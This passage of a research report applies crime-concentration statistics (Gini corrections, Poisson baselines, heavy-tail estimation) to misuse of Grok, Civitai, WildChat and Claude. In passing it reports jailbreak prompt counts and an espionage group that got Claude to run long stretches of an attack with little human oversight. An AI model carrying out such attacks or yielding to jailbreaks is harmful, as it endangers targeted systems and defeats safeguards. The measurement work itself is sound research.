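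An earlier study of Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, has better data on individual accounts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Most are general image generators that someone has trained further to depict one real person. By the end of 2024, a total of 2,804 users had uploaded 34,439 of these models, an average of 12 each, but one user had uploaded 975.

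About half of the uploaders, 1,397 people, had shared only one model. Together they supplied 4% of the models, whereas one-time requesters on Grok supplied 44% of the cases. This may be because the first model is the hardest to make. Training a model took some technical knowledge, a powerful graphics card and at least 20 photographs of the target, but someone who had learned the method could repeat it in about 15 minutes. A request to Grok took one sentence, so someone could act on a passing impulse.

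There may be explanations other than effort. The Civitai data cover just over two years and the Grok data cover 37 days, so Civitai's users had far more time to build up large totals. Models also differ from images in that thousands of people can download a model and each make as many images as they like. Even the most prolific uploader had under 3% of the models, so a handful of accounts did not dominate the site.

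### Private chatbots

WildChat is the closest public equivalent to the Grok data for private conversations with a chatbot. In *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released about a million of its conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. They searched for seven well-known "jailbreak" prompts, ready-made texts that circulate online and are meant to get a chatbot to break its rules. For each prompt, they published the number of uses and the number of users, whom they identified by network address.

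| Prompt | Uses | Addresses | Uses per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Second | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| Third | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| Remaining three combined | 1,038 | At most 173 | At least 6.0 |

The last column and the totals for the remaining three prompts are calculated from the published counts. Some addresses probably used more than one of the prompts, so the seven prompts together involved at most 1,297 addresses, about 0.6% of the 204,736 in the dataset.

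These people came back more often than Grok's requesters did. Even the prompt with the lowest average had 4.4 uses per address, compared with 1.8 cases per requester on Grok. But the WildChat period was much longer, and somebody who finds a prompt that works has an obvious reason to reuse it in each new conversation.

The averages don't show how the uses were divided. The top prompt was used 3,903 times by 211 addresses, an average of 18.5 uses each. The Gini coefficient among those addresses would have been close to 0 if they had shared the uses almost equally, but about 0.94 if 210 of them had used the prompt once each and one had made all the other uses.

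In this case, outsiders can check whether misuse is concentrated among a few users by counting uses per address in the public data, although addresses don't reliably identify individual people.

The result would also describe an unusual service at an early stage of chatbot use. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues flagged a higher proportion of its messages as toxic than in five comparable datasets. Searching for known prompts misses users who broke the rules in their own words. The counts are weak evidence about who misuses a chatbot in 2026, though they are useful as history.

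### What AI companies disclose

The companies that run private chatbots could answer this question for their own services. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enforcement figures and case studies, but the documents described below contain totals and selected examples and don't show how violations are distributed across accounts.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the Hub's January edition, the figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million, so the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have become better at detecting violations, or a few operators may have opened millions of accounts, so the increase doesn't show that misuse became eight times as common or spread to eight times as many people.

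A count of bans can't show how concentrated misuse is, because an account that broke a rule once counts the same as one that broke it ten thousand times. The count can also include people who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from an unsupported country and made nothing harmful. Some bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and Anthropic reversed the ban in 42,000 of them.

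OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. According to an earlier OpenAI report on child safety, the company may submit several reports about the same user or the same content, so the number of users reported could be far lower.

The companies' threat reports describe fewer accounts in much more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, but a network might contain three accounts or three thousand. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media comments about American data centres and tariffs. It quotes their instructions and shows their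 cartoons, but doesn't give the number of accounts in either group or how much each account produced.

Anthropic has come closer to publishing data by account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. It matched each account's behaviour to a public catalogue of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 observations, an average of 16.7 per account, which is very close to the median of 16 techniques.

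The observations seem to measure the variety of an account's techniques, not how often it used them, so the small gap between mean and median may not mean that misuse was spread evenly. An account that wrote one piece of malware could get the same score as one that wrote a thousand. Guru and colleagues also chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify them, which probably excluded many accounts with little activity.

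Anthropic found that the most dangerous accounts were not always the most prolific. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which was only weakly correlated (0.27) with the number of techniques the account used. One group of spies that had broken into government systems received the maximum score, although it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Unlike those accounts, it had got Claude to carry out long stretches of an attack with little human direction. Anthropic devised the score itself and based it partly on observed harm, but the example shows why ranking accounts by volume can miss the one that matters most.

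Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the only one of these documents that divides a large volume of activity among the parties responsible. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of breaching Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

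The exchanges were extremely concentrated by operator, with one company responsible for nearly 80% of them. But accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so a ranking of accounts might not have revealed a dominant user. Copying a model is a different kind of misuse from making harmful content, and the attribution is Anthropic's claim about its competitors. Still, Anthropic has shown that it can link accounts to operators and publish the totals when it wants to.

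Outsiders cannot use these disclosures to calculate the Gini coefficient for misuse of Claude or ChatGPT, or the share of misuse that comes from the most active 1% of misusers. They cannot calculate what proportion of users ever misuse either system, because the companies do not publish the number of accounts with at least one confirmed violation. They also cannot work out how many people are behind the banned accounts.

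Researchers can get better data on Grok's use on X. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied for data under a European Union law that lets researchers request access to platforms' public data, but X refused. They then collected the conversations through ten accounts of their own, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. Their data exclude Grok's own website, where, according to CIR, people could still make nudified images without logging in after X had put the public version behind a paywall.

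A few totals would provide much of the missing evidence on private chatbots. Fontana and colleagues' counts of requesters, cases, one-time requesters and cases from the top nine accounts were enough to narrow the Gini coefficient to a range of about 0.03. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish the same counts for each type of violation, along with the total number of active accounts.

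## How much of the inequality comes from chance or from heavy use?

Researchers can estimate how much inequality luck and heavy use would produce if every user were equally inclined to make harmful content, and compare that estimate with the inequality they observed.

### What chance alone would produce

When there are far fewer harmful events than users, most users must have none. The 19,998 accounts that asked Grok for an image had 1,526 confirmed cases of sexualised imagery between them, so at least 18,472 accounts had no case. Even if the cases had been divided as equally as possible, with one each for 1,526 accounts, the Gini coefficient among all image users would have been 0.92.

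Luck makes the division slightly less equal than that. Imagine dropping 1,526 balls at random into 19,998 boxes. Most balls land in an empty box, but a few land in a box that already has one. The Poisson distribution predicts how many boxes will have no balls, one ball, two balls and so on. It needs only the average number per box, written λ, which here is 1,526/19,998 = 0.0763 cases per account. The probability that an account has exactly *k* cases is:

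P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

For *k* = 0 this gives 0.9265, so about 18,529 accounts would have no case and 1,469 would have at least one. For *k* = 1 it gives 0.0707, or 1,414 accounts, which leaves about 55 with two or more cases.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with at least one case | 839 | 1,469 |
| Accounts with exactly one case | 669 | 1,414 |
| Accounts with two or more cases | 170 | 55 |
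| Cases from accounts with two or more | 857 | 112 |
| Cases from the nine most active accounts | 309 | About 19 |
| Gini coefficient, all image users | 0.975 | 0.929 |
| Gini coefficient, accounts with a case | 0.39–0.42 | 0.04 |

The chance column is calculated here from the counts that Fontana and colleagues published.

The 0.929 comes from a formula. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two randomly chosen accounts, divided by twice the mean, which here is 2λ. Call the two accounts' counts X and Y. For any Poisson count X, the average of X × f(X) equals λ times the average of f(X + 1), whatever the function f. Applying this rule to the cases where X is larger than Y shows that they contribute λ × [P(X ≥ Y) − P(X ≥ Y + 2)] to the average gap. The difference between those two probabilities is the probability that the accounts tie or that X is exactly one ahead. The cases where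 Y is larger contribute the same amount, so the average gap is 2λ times that probability. Dividing by 2λ leaves:

G = P(tie) + P(X is one ahead) = e^(−2λ) × [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most spreadsheets can calculate. For Grok, the probability of a tie is 0.863 and the probability that X is one ahead is 0.066, for a total of 0.929. When λ is small, the result is close to 1 − λ.

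The raw coefficient of 0.975 is therefore weak evidence of concentration, because chance would have produced 0.929 even if all users were equally inclined. The rest of the table is much stronger evidence, because chance among such users cannot explain it. Fontana and colleagues found three times as many repeat requesters as chance would produce. The nine most active accounts had 309 cases, compared with about 19 expected by chance, and at least ten accounts had four or more cases, compared with an expected 0.03.

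### Correcting the Gini coefficient for rare events

Criminologists had the same problem when they counted crimes on streets. David Weisburd's *The law of crime concentration and the criminology of place* (2015) proposed a law that a given proportion of crime falls on a similar percentage of streets in every city. In the cities he studied, half of all crime occurred on roughly 4–6% of street segments, which are about a block long. The law set off a debate about measurement, because most segments would have no crimes of a rare type in a given year even if those crimes occurred at random.

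*More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) illustrates the problem with ten places that have one crime each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. If a researcher deletes half the crimes at random, five places have one crime and five have none, and the coefficient rises to 0.5 even though nothing about the places has changed.

Their solution is to replace the line of equality with the most equal division that whole crimes allow. With *n* places and *c* crimes, where *c* is smaller than *n*, the most equal Lorenz curve stays flat until it reaches the last *c* places and then rises in a straight line. They measure the area between this line and the actual curve, as a fraction of the whole area under the line. Their published formula is G′ = max(*n*/*c*, 1) × (G − 1) + 1. When places outnumber crimes, this is the same as:

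G′ = 1 − (*n*/*c*) × (1 − G)

When there are at least as many crimes as places, G′ equals the ordinary Gini coefficient.

The adjustment changed a comparison of two crimes in The Hague, where police recorded 37,121 break-ins and 7,135 assaults across 14,375 street segments from 2007 to 2009. The ordinary Gini coefficient was 0.73 for break-ins and 0.86 for assaults, which made assaults look much more concentrated. The adjusted coefficient was 0.73 for break-ins and 0.72 for assaults, so the apparent difference came from the rarity of assaults.

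For Grok, *n*/*c* is 13.1, so the adjusted coefficient is about 1 − 13.1 × 0.025 = 0.67 for the observed data and 1 − 13.1 × 0.071 = 0.07 for the chance baseline. The gap is much easier to see in these adjusted coefficients than in the raw ones, which are 0.975 and 0.929.

The adjustment also solves much of the problem of silent users. Combining it with the earlier formula for G(all) makes *n* cancel out, leaving:

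G′ = 1 − (1 − G(contributors)) / (average cases per contributor)

The adjusted coefficient for Grok would therefore be 0.67 whether the list included 19,998 image users or every account on X. This holds only while users outnumber cases, so the choice of user base would matter again for a very common type of harm.

An adjusted coefficient of 0 means the cases were spread as widely as possible, but chance alone would produce a higher value. For Grok, the chance value is only slightly above 0 because cases were so rare that few accounts would have had two by luck. But if the same 19,998 accounts had shared 19,998 cases at random, the adjusted coefficient would have been 0.52. Researchers should therefore report the value expected by chance beside the adjusted coefficient, especially when the average is close to one case per user.

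### Random baselines and underlying rates

Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, compare crime data with a random baseline. They randomly assign a city's crimes to its street segments many times and find the average percentage of segments needed to account for a quarter or half of the crimes. They then subtract the percentage needed in the real data to get the "marginal concentration". If 10% of segments would account for a quarter of crimes by chance and 4% actually do, the marginal concentration is 6 percentage points.

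Their simulations also show why dropping the places with no crimes, as other researchers had suggested, isn't enough. When they scattered 300 crimes at random over 1,000 segments, the crimes fell on only 251 to 268 different segments in 95% of simulations. Some segments had two or more crimes by chance, so crime looked concentrated even among the segments that had any. Chance also raises a Gini coefficient among contributors, although for Grok it accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.39–0.42.

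By Chalfin and colleagues' method, half of the Grok cases would have come from about 706 accounts (3.5% of image users) by chance. They actually came from between 123 and 139 accounts, or at most 0.7% of image users. Both account figures were calculated for this report. The difference between the percentages, called the marginal concentration, is at least 2.8 percentage points. It is hard to compare with other studies because adding silent users shrinks both percentages and therefore the difference. It is clearer to say that half of the cases would have come from at least five times as many accounts by chance.

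Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues raise a different objection in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*. They want to know how unequal the underlying rates are, meaning each place's long-run average number of crimes. When there are few crimes, the ordinary Gini coefficient overestimates this inequality and Bernasco and Steenbeek's adjusted version underestimates it. For example, suppose researchers record only ten harmful requests on a platform with a million users. The requests will probably come from ten different accounts, which gives an adjusted coefficient of 0, even if a few thousand people make nearly all such requests in the long run.

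Mohler and colleagues assume that the underlying rates follow a gamma distribution, which can describe anything from near equality to extreme inequality, and that each place's actual count varies around its rate by chance. They fit this distribution to the counts and calculate the Gini coefficient of the rates instead of the counts. In simulations, this method came close to the correct answer with a few hundred events, whereas the ordinary measures needed several thousand. They also applied it to 8,911 homicides across 6,524 grid cells in Chicago, and their estimate of the Gini coefficient stayed below 0.75. A simulation based on those data suggested that the ordinary coefficient would need more than 20,000 homicides to settle at the same value.

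The method works only if the assumed curve is roughly right, and for Grok it doesn't seem to be. A gamma distribution fitted to the average and the number of accounts with no case has a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. But it predicts 506 one-time and 333 repeat requesters, while the actual numbers were 669 and 170, so the 0.95 is not a reliable estimate. A mixture model, as used in *measuring the distribution of crime and its concentration*, might fit better. It divides people into a few groups with different rates, such as a large group who almost never make these requests, a smaller group who occasionally do and a very small group who do so constantly.

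The adjusted Gini coefficient is useful for describing how unevenly the harm that occurred was spread across accounts. Mohler and colleagues' method is more useful for predicting who will cause harm next, because it estimates how much users differ in their tendency to cause it.

All of these baselines also assume that one event doesn't lead to another, which is often untrue of image requests. One request that Fontana and colleagues describe came from a user who was dissatisfied with the previous image and wanted a different pose. If users often retry like this, an account with four cases may have made one original request and three revisions, and there will be more repeat requesters than the Poisson baseline predicts even if everyone makes original requests equally often.

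Mohler and colleagues tested how much this can matter by simulating events that each triggered 0.7 further events on average. The true Gini coefficient of the rates at which new bursts started was 0.54. When the follow-up events came quickly, their method estimated 0.84 from 2,500 events. Keeping only the events that seemed to start a burst reduced the estimate to 0.64. The equivalent for Grok would be to count sessions instead of requests, treating several edits of one photograph within an hour as one case.

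### When heavy users produce more of everything

An account may also produce more harmful content because it produces more content of every kind. Suppose 1,000 people use an image generator. In one month, 900 light users make 10 images each, 90 moderate users make 100 each and 10 heavy users make 1,000 each. One in ten of each user's images is harmful, so no user is more inclined than another to misuse the generator.

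The light users make one harmful image each, the moderate users 10 and the heavy users 100, for a total of 2,800. The top 1% of users therefore make 36% of the harmful images, and the Gini coefficient is 0.61. Both figures are the same for all images, harmful or not, so they don't show that there is a small group of dedicated abusers.

The simplest check is therefore to compare a group's share of the harmful content with its share of all content. In this example, the top 1% made 36% of both. In the 2016 fake news study by Grinberg and colleagues, the top 1% accounted for 82% of links to fake news and 49% of all political links, so their political links were nearly five times as likely as other people's to lead to fake news.

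A more complete check uses the whole ranking. Health economists study whether illness falls mainly on the poor by ranking people by income and plotting the cumulative share of illness. This concentration curve is like a Lorenz curve, except that it ranks people by one variable and adds up another. The concentration index is twice the area between the line of equality and the curve, and it is negative if the curve runs mostly above the line. For harmful content, one can rank accounts by total activity and plot the cumulative share of harmful items.

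If every user has the same harm rate, the concentration index of harmful content equals the Gini coefficient of total activity. A higher index means that harmful content is more concentrated among the busier accounts than activity is, and a lower one means that it is less so. The table uses the same 1,000 users and 2,800 harmful images but varies which users made the images.

| Who made the harmful images | Gini coefficient of harmful images | Concentration index, by total activity | Index minus Gini of activity (0.61) |
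|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the same rate | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 28 moderate users, who made nothing else | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 280 light users, who made nothing else | 0.72 | −0.10 | −0.71 |

The Gini coefficient is higher when 280 light users make all the harmful images than when everyone has the same harm rate, even though heavy use does not cause the inequality in the first case. The concentration index shows this. But the index measures only how harm varies with activity, so it cannot detect differences between equally active users. If a tenth of the users at each level of activity made all the harmful images, the index would still be about 0.61, so it should be reported alongside the Gini coefficient.

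Activity should mean the number of opportunities a user had to produce the kind of harm in question. For harmful images on Grok, this would be the number of image requests, since someone who asks hundreds of factual questions has had no opportunity to generate an image.

### Evidence on heavy use

In *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021) distinguished the people who shared the most misinformation from those who sent the most messages. They studied 155 public political groups in Brazil during six weeks around the 2018 elections, and found between 405 and 771 messages a week that matched claims fact-checkers had found to be false. Each week, the ten people who shared the most misinformation sent 8–26% of it.

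Nobre and colleagues compared these ten top misinformation sharers with the ten most active of the remaining users, some of whom sent over 1,000 messages in a week. The top misinformation sharers sent fewer messages in total but more misinformation. The grouping makes this result more convincing, because anyone who qualified for both groups was counted only as a top misinformation sharer, which would have raised that group's total activity.

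The top misinformation sharers sent far more messages than ordinary users. Heavy use probably helped them reach the top ten, but it can't be the whole explanation, since more active users shared less misinformation. Fact-checkers examine only some false claims, so an active user who spread obscure falsehoods would look harmless in these data.

A larger share of heavy users' content may also be unreliable, which would make activity and inclination hard to separate. *Easy-access online social media metrics can foster the identification of misinformation sharing* (Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) scored about 1.7 million Twitter users by the credibility of the news sources they linked to. Among accounts that looked like regular users, the median user in the lowest-scoring 30% posted 3.26 tweets a day, compared with 1.94 in the highest-scoring 30%. The score depends on which sources people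 share, not on how many links they post, so the difference isn't simply a result of volume.

However, the relationship was weak. After Számely and colleagues controlled for followers, accounts followed and account age, a one-standard-deviation increase in tweeting raised the probability of being in the low group by only 0.23 percentage points. They had also excluded accounts that averaged more than 32 tweets a day, which makes sense for a study of regular users but removes the kind of account that dominated fake news sharing in 2016.

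For Grok, the published counts aren't enough to test the effect of heavy use, because Fontana and colleagues didn't report how many images each account requested in total. About 3% of the image conversations they analysed were confirmed cases. At that rate, the nine most active requesters would have needed about 10,100 image conversations, or over 1,100 each, to reach their 309 cases. That total is a fifth of all the image conversations in the sample, so heavy use alone seems an unlikely explanation, though an automated account could have made that many requests.

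Fontana and colleagues could settle this with their own data by testing chance and heavy use together. They would keep each account's number of image conversations, assign the 1,526 "confirmed case" labels at random among the 50,041 conversations, and recalculate the Gini coefficient and the top nine's share. Repeating this a thousand times would show the range that chance and heavy use can produce. An account with 100 image conversations would get about three cases on average, instead of the 0.08 that the simple Poisson baseline gives every account. If the observed figures fell far outside this range, some users must have been more inclined than others to make these requests, or to keep revising them.

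Adjusting for how much each account is used helps explain why some accounts produce more harm, but it doesn't change how much harm they do. An account that makes 100 harmful images does the same damage whether those are all of its images or a tenth of them.

### Do the top accounts stay on top?

Checking the same accounts in a later period also helps separate luck from lasting differences, because luck doesn't carry over. In the chance baseline for Grok, 55 accounts have two or more cases each, for a total of 112, or 7% of all cases. Over another period of the same length, those accounts would have only about four cases, or 0.3%, because they were no more likely than others to have cases in the first place.

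This is an extreme example of regression to the mean. Accounts usually reach the top of a ranking through a mixture of inclination, heavy use and luck. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so as a group they tend to be closer to average next time. A company that warns its worst 100 accounts in January will probably see them cause less harm in February even if the warnings had no effect. To measure the effect, it would have to warn only a random half of the 100 and compare them with the other half.

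Hipp and Kim (2016) turned this idea into a measure of concentration in *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes*. They ranked the street segments in 42 southern Californian cities by the previous year's crimes, then calculated what share of the current year's crimes occurred on the top 5%. If the earlier ranking were due to chance alone, those segments would have about 5% of the current crimes. The same test works for accounts. If chance alone determined the ranking, last month's top 1% of accounts would produce about 1% of this month's harmful content, so a share of 40% would mean that the ranking reflected lasting differences between accounts.

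Chalfin and colleagues object that Hipp and Kim's measure captures persistence rather than concentration. They imagine a city with 1,000 street segments and ten homicides a year, each on a different segment. If the same ten segments have one homicide each in two consecutive years, the measure is 100%, although the homicides within each year are spread as widely as possible. The distinction is valid, but the example also shows why persistence is useful. Ten random homicides would almost never fall on the same ten segments two years in a row, so the repetition would be overwhelming evidence that those segments are more dangerous, which could not be learned from a single year's data.

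Concentration can also be real even when it doesn't persist in the same places or accounts. Chalfin and colleagues give the example of a large store that relocates, which moves the shoplifting to the new address. Similarly, if a platform bans its worst accounts each month and their owners open new ones, the old accounts will disappear from the ranking even though the same people are still responsible. A persistence test should therefore follow linked accounts where possible and leave out periods when the platform was suspending many users.

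Nobre and colleagues describe drastic weekly change in who shared the most misinformation in the WhatsApp groups. Across five week-to-week comparisons, one, two, one, four and one of the top ten sharers were still in the top ten the following week, an average of 1.8. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random groups of ten from about 1,900 users would have only 0.05 members in common on average.

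Much of the turnover is probably regression to the mean. Users who shared any misinformation averaged fewer than two such messages a week, so two or three extra messages could move someone a long way up the ranking. By contrast, the heaviest fake news sharers in Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' August 2020 ranking of Twitter users kept most of their share over the next three months. That ranking covered a whole month and many more links per person, so chance affected it less. The studies also measured persistence differently, so their results don't show that misinformation sharers are more persistent on Twitter than on WhatsApp.

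The WhatsApp groups' rankings were much more stable than their members'. Of the quarter of groups with the most misinformation, 72–85% were still in the top quarter a week later, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But groups with more misinformation also tended to have more messages overall, with a correlation of 0.83. Large, busy groups tend to stay that way, so they could remain near the top without an unusually high proportion of misinformation.

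For accounts too, persistence can rule out luck but not heavy use. Someone who uses an image generator constantly will stay near the top of a ranking by number of harmful images even if their harm rate, the proportion of their content that is harmful, is average. To rule out heavy use as well, researchers could rank accounts by harm rate in one period and check whether the same accounts rank high in the next. They would need to set a minimum number of items per account, because someone whose only image was harmful has a harm rate of 100%.

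## How do heavy tails, partial samples and detection errors distort the figures?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that each account's count is accurate. In practice, researchers may have data on only some accounts or posts, and they often rely on a classifier that makes mistakes to decide which posts to count.

### Samples that miss the largest accounts

Suppose harmful posts per account follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1. By the formula for top shares given earlier, the most active 0.0001% of accounts (one in a million) make about 28% of all harmful posts. A random sample of 1,000 accounts has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of these accounts, so almost every sample of that size will make harmful posting look more equal than it is.

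The rare sample that includes one of these accounts will overstate concentration, but not by enough to offset the understatement in the other samples, because a top share cannot exceed 100%. The average over many samples is therefore too low. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, proved this for top shares and measured the gap by simulation. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, ran similar simulations for the Gini coefficient. Both used an exponent of 1.1.

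| Accounts in the sample | Average Gini coefficient (true value 0.833) | Average top 1% share (true value 65.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 53.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.790 | 58.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.802 | 59.2% |

The bias depends heavily on the exponent and is weak when the exponent is near 2. Even at 1.5, the most active one in a million accounts make only 1% of the posts, so missing them matters much less than at lower exponents. Taleb and Douady conjecture that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(*a* − 1), where *n* is the number of accounts and *a* is the exponent. Halving the bias would then take about a thousand times as many accounts at an exponent of 1.1, but only four times as many at 1.5.

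A company with a complete log of last month's harmful requests can calculate exactly what share of them came from the top 1% of users. Taleb and Douady object that even complete data are only one outcome of an underlying process, which might next time produce an account with far more harmful requests. Their objection is a good reason not to use the figure as a forecast, but the figure is still correct for that month.

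### Comparing groups of different sizes

The bias shrinks as the number of accounts grows, so a large group tends to look more concentrated than a small one. If a platform grew from 1,000 to 100,000 contributors and the exponent stayed at 1.1, the top 1% share would rise from about 41% to 54% on average. An analyst could conclude that a few users had begun to produce more of the content, even though users' behaviour had not changed.

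Merging groups has a similar effect. Suppose two countries have 100 contributors each. In the first, two accounts made 50 harmful posts each and the other 98 made one each, so the top 1% (one account) made 25% of the posts. In the second, everyone made one post, so the top 1% made 1%. When the lists are merged, the top 1% is the two accounts with 50 posts each, which made 34% of all posts, a higher share than in either country. Taleb and Douady prove that a merged group's top share is never lower than the average of the separate shares, weighted by each group's total.

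The Gini coefficient is also biased in small groups, even without a heavy tail. *Reliable Inference for the Gini Index* (Davidson, 2008) shows that the usual estimate is too low by about G/*n* on average, where G is the true value and *n* is the number of accounts sampled. If the true value is 0.60, samples of ten accounts will average about 0.54, while samples of 1,000 will average 0.599. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), which gives Gini's own 1914 version, removes most of this bias. *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) reports that the bias has often misled economists about trends in industry concentration, and that the bias left after the adjustment can be upward or downward. The adjustment doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem, since Fontanari and colleagues had already applied it to the coefficients in the table.

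Comparing equal numbers of accounts is safer. A researcher can draw many random subsets from the larger group, each the size of the smaller one, and compare the subsets' average figure with the smaller group's.

### Estimating the tail

Both pairs of simulations point to the same remedy, which is to estimate the tail exponent first and calculate the concentration measure from it. For a Pareto distribution that starts at a count of *m*, the estimate is:

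*a* = *n* / [ln(x₁/*m*) + ln(x₂/*m*) + … + ln(xₙ/*m*)]

The Gini coefficient is then 1/(2*a* − 1), as before. Fontanari and colleagues got the correct average of 0.833 this way with 1,000 simulated accounts, but the standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.05 by their formula.

Fontanari and colleagues also propose a correction for cases where researchers can't justify a full model of the data. With a heavy tail, most samples give a Gini coefficient below the average across samples, and a few give one far above it. The correction raises the estimate by the distance between the most common value and the average. It helps most with samples of up to about 1,000, but it also requires an estimate of the exponent, and they advise using it with caution.

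Small errors in the exponent greatly change the top 1% share. If 100 accounts give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8, which corresponds to top 1% shares from 46% down to 13%.

Estimating the exponent also helps only if the counts follow a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a way to test this:

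1. Find the count above which a power law fits best, and estimate the exponent from the accounts above it.
2. Simulate many data sets from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives, such as a lognormal distribution, to see which makes the data more likely.

Many researchers instead plot the data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line as a sign of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three plots looked roughly straight. With so few values, their own test also failed to rule out a power law for the other two. They recommend having about 1,000 values in the tail to estimate where it begins, but the Grok sample has only 170 accounts with more than one case.

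The formula above is for continuous quantities, but post counts are whole numbers. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to 10,000 whole numbers with a true tail exponent of 1.5, they estimated it as 3.46, which would turn a Gini coefficient of 0.50 into 0.17. They provide a separate method for whole numbers. (Their exponents are one higher than the tail exponents used here, so their typical range of 2 to 3 corresponds to 1 to 2.) Rate limits also cap how much an account can post, and an ordinary power law can imply accounts that exceed the cap. A power law with a cut-off is therefore worth testing as an alternative.

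### When bootstrap intervals fail

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw accounts at random from their own sample, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, then recalculate the Gini coefficient. After a thousand or more repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. But if the original sample missed the largest accounts, every resample will miss them too.

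Davidson tested a refined version of the bootstrap on samples of 100 from Pareto distributions. Its 95% intervals contained the true Gini coefficient 94% of the time at exponents of 10 and 5, but only 89% at an exponent of 2. He considers reasonable inference about the coefficient impossible at exponents of 2 or below. An exponent above 2 doesn't guarantee reliable intervals, because they did as badly for a very unequal lognormal distribution, which has no power-law tail, as for the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.

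The Theil index can be even less reliable. *Reliable inference for inequality measures with heavy-tailed distribution*, by Dufour, Flachaire and Khalaf, reports results for three cases with samples of 500. In the heaviest-tailed case, 95% bootstrap intervals for the index contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 65% for intervals from the standard formula.

A single large value can noticeably change a measure of inequality. Davidson and Flachaire (2005), in *Asymptotic and Bootstrap Inference for Inequality and Poverty Measures*, simulated 100 incomes and got a Theil index of 0.164. Removing one high income reduced it to 0.145, while removing any other changed it by less than 0.005. The influential income was not extraordinary, since about one person in 440 would earn more. They got better results with a bootstrap that draws the largest values from a fitted Pareto distribution,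 so resamples can contain values larger than any in the data.

The choice of method also affects whether a change over time is statistically significant. Herault and Jenkins (2025), in *Assessing the Statistical Significance of Inequality Differences*, applied four methods to British household incomes from 1977 to 2018. They found more significant differences between years when they modelled the top incomes with a Pareto distribution than when they used the standard method. They also found that rules of thumb, such as treating any change of one or two percentage points in the Gini coefficient as significant, were unreliable. A platform that reports a rise in its Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.62 should therefore publish a confidence interval for the change.

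### Sampling users or sampling posts

A researcher can sample users and collect everything they posted, which keeps each person's count intact. If the researcher instead samples posts and counts how many came from each user, the counts shrink and some users don't appear at all.

Suppose a sample includes each request with probability 0.1. A user with ten requests has a 35% (0.9¹⁰) chance of not appearing in it, a 39% chance of appearing as a one-time user and a 26% chance of appearing as a repeat user. If 1,000 users made ten requests each, the true Gini coefficient would be 0. But the sample would contain only about 651 of them, the Gini coefficient among those users would be about 0.23, and the about 264 who appeared as repeat users would account for 61% of the sampled requests.

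The measured proportion of one-time users can be too high or too low. The sample makes some repeat users look like one-time users, but it also misses nine in ten of the real one-time users.

Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok conversations rather than users. They collected up to about 60,000 conversations a day but did not report what fraction of Grok's public conversations they captured. If they captured a tenth, then about 2,040 people with exactly five cases each would have produced 669 accounts with one case in the sample and about 166 with more than one. The study found 669 and 170. The published split between one-time and repeat requesters is therefore compatible with a population in which everyone made more than one request.

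That hypothetical population cannot account for the nine most active accounts, which averaged 34 cases each. Their 20% share of cases is more reliable than the split, because sampling posts reduces every account's count by roughly the same proportion. But the sample probably missed many of the other requesters, so the nine may be a much smaller fraction of all requesters than the published 1.1%. If there were 2,040 requesters, the nine would be about 0.4% of them.

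Users' chances of being included probably varied too. The researchers retrieved conversations in batches of about twenty. When Grok was busy, each batch covered a shorter stretch of time, so people who used it at busy hours were less likely to appear in the sample.

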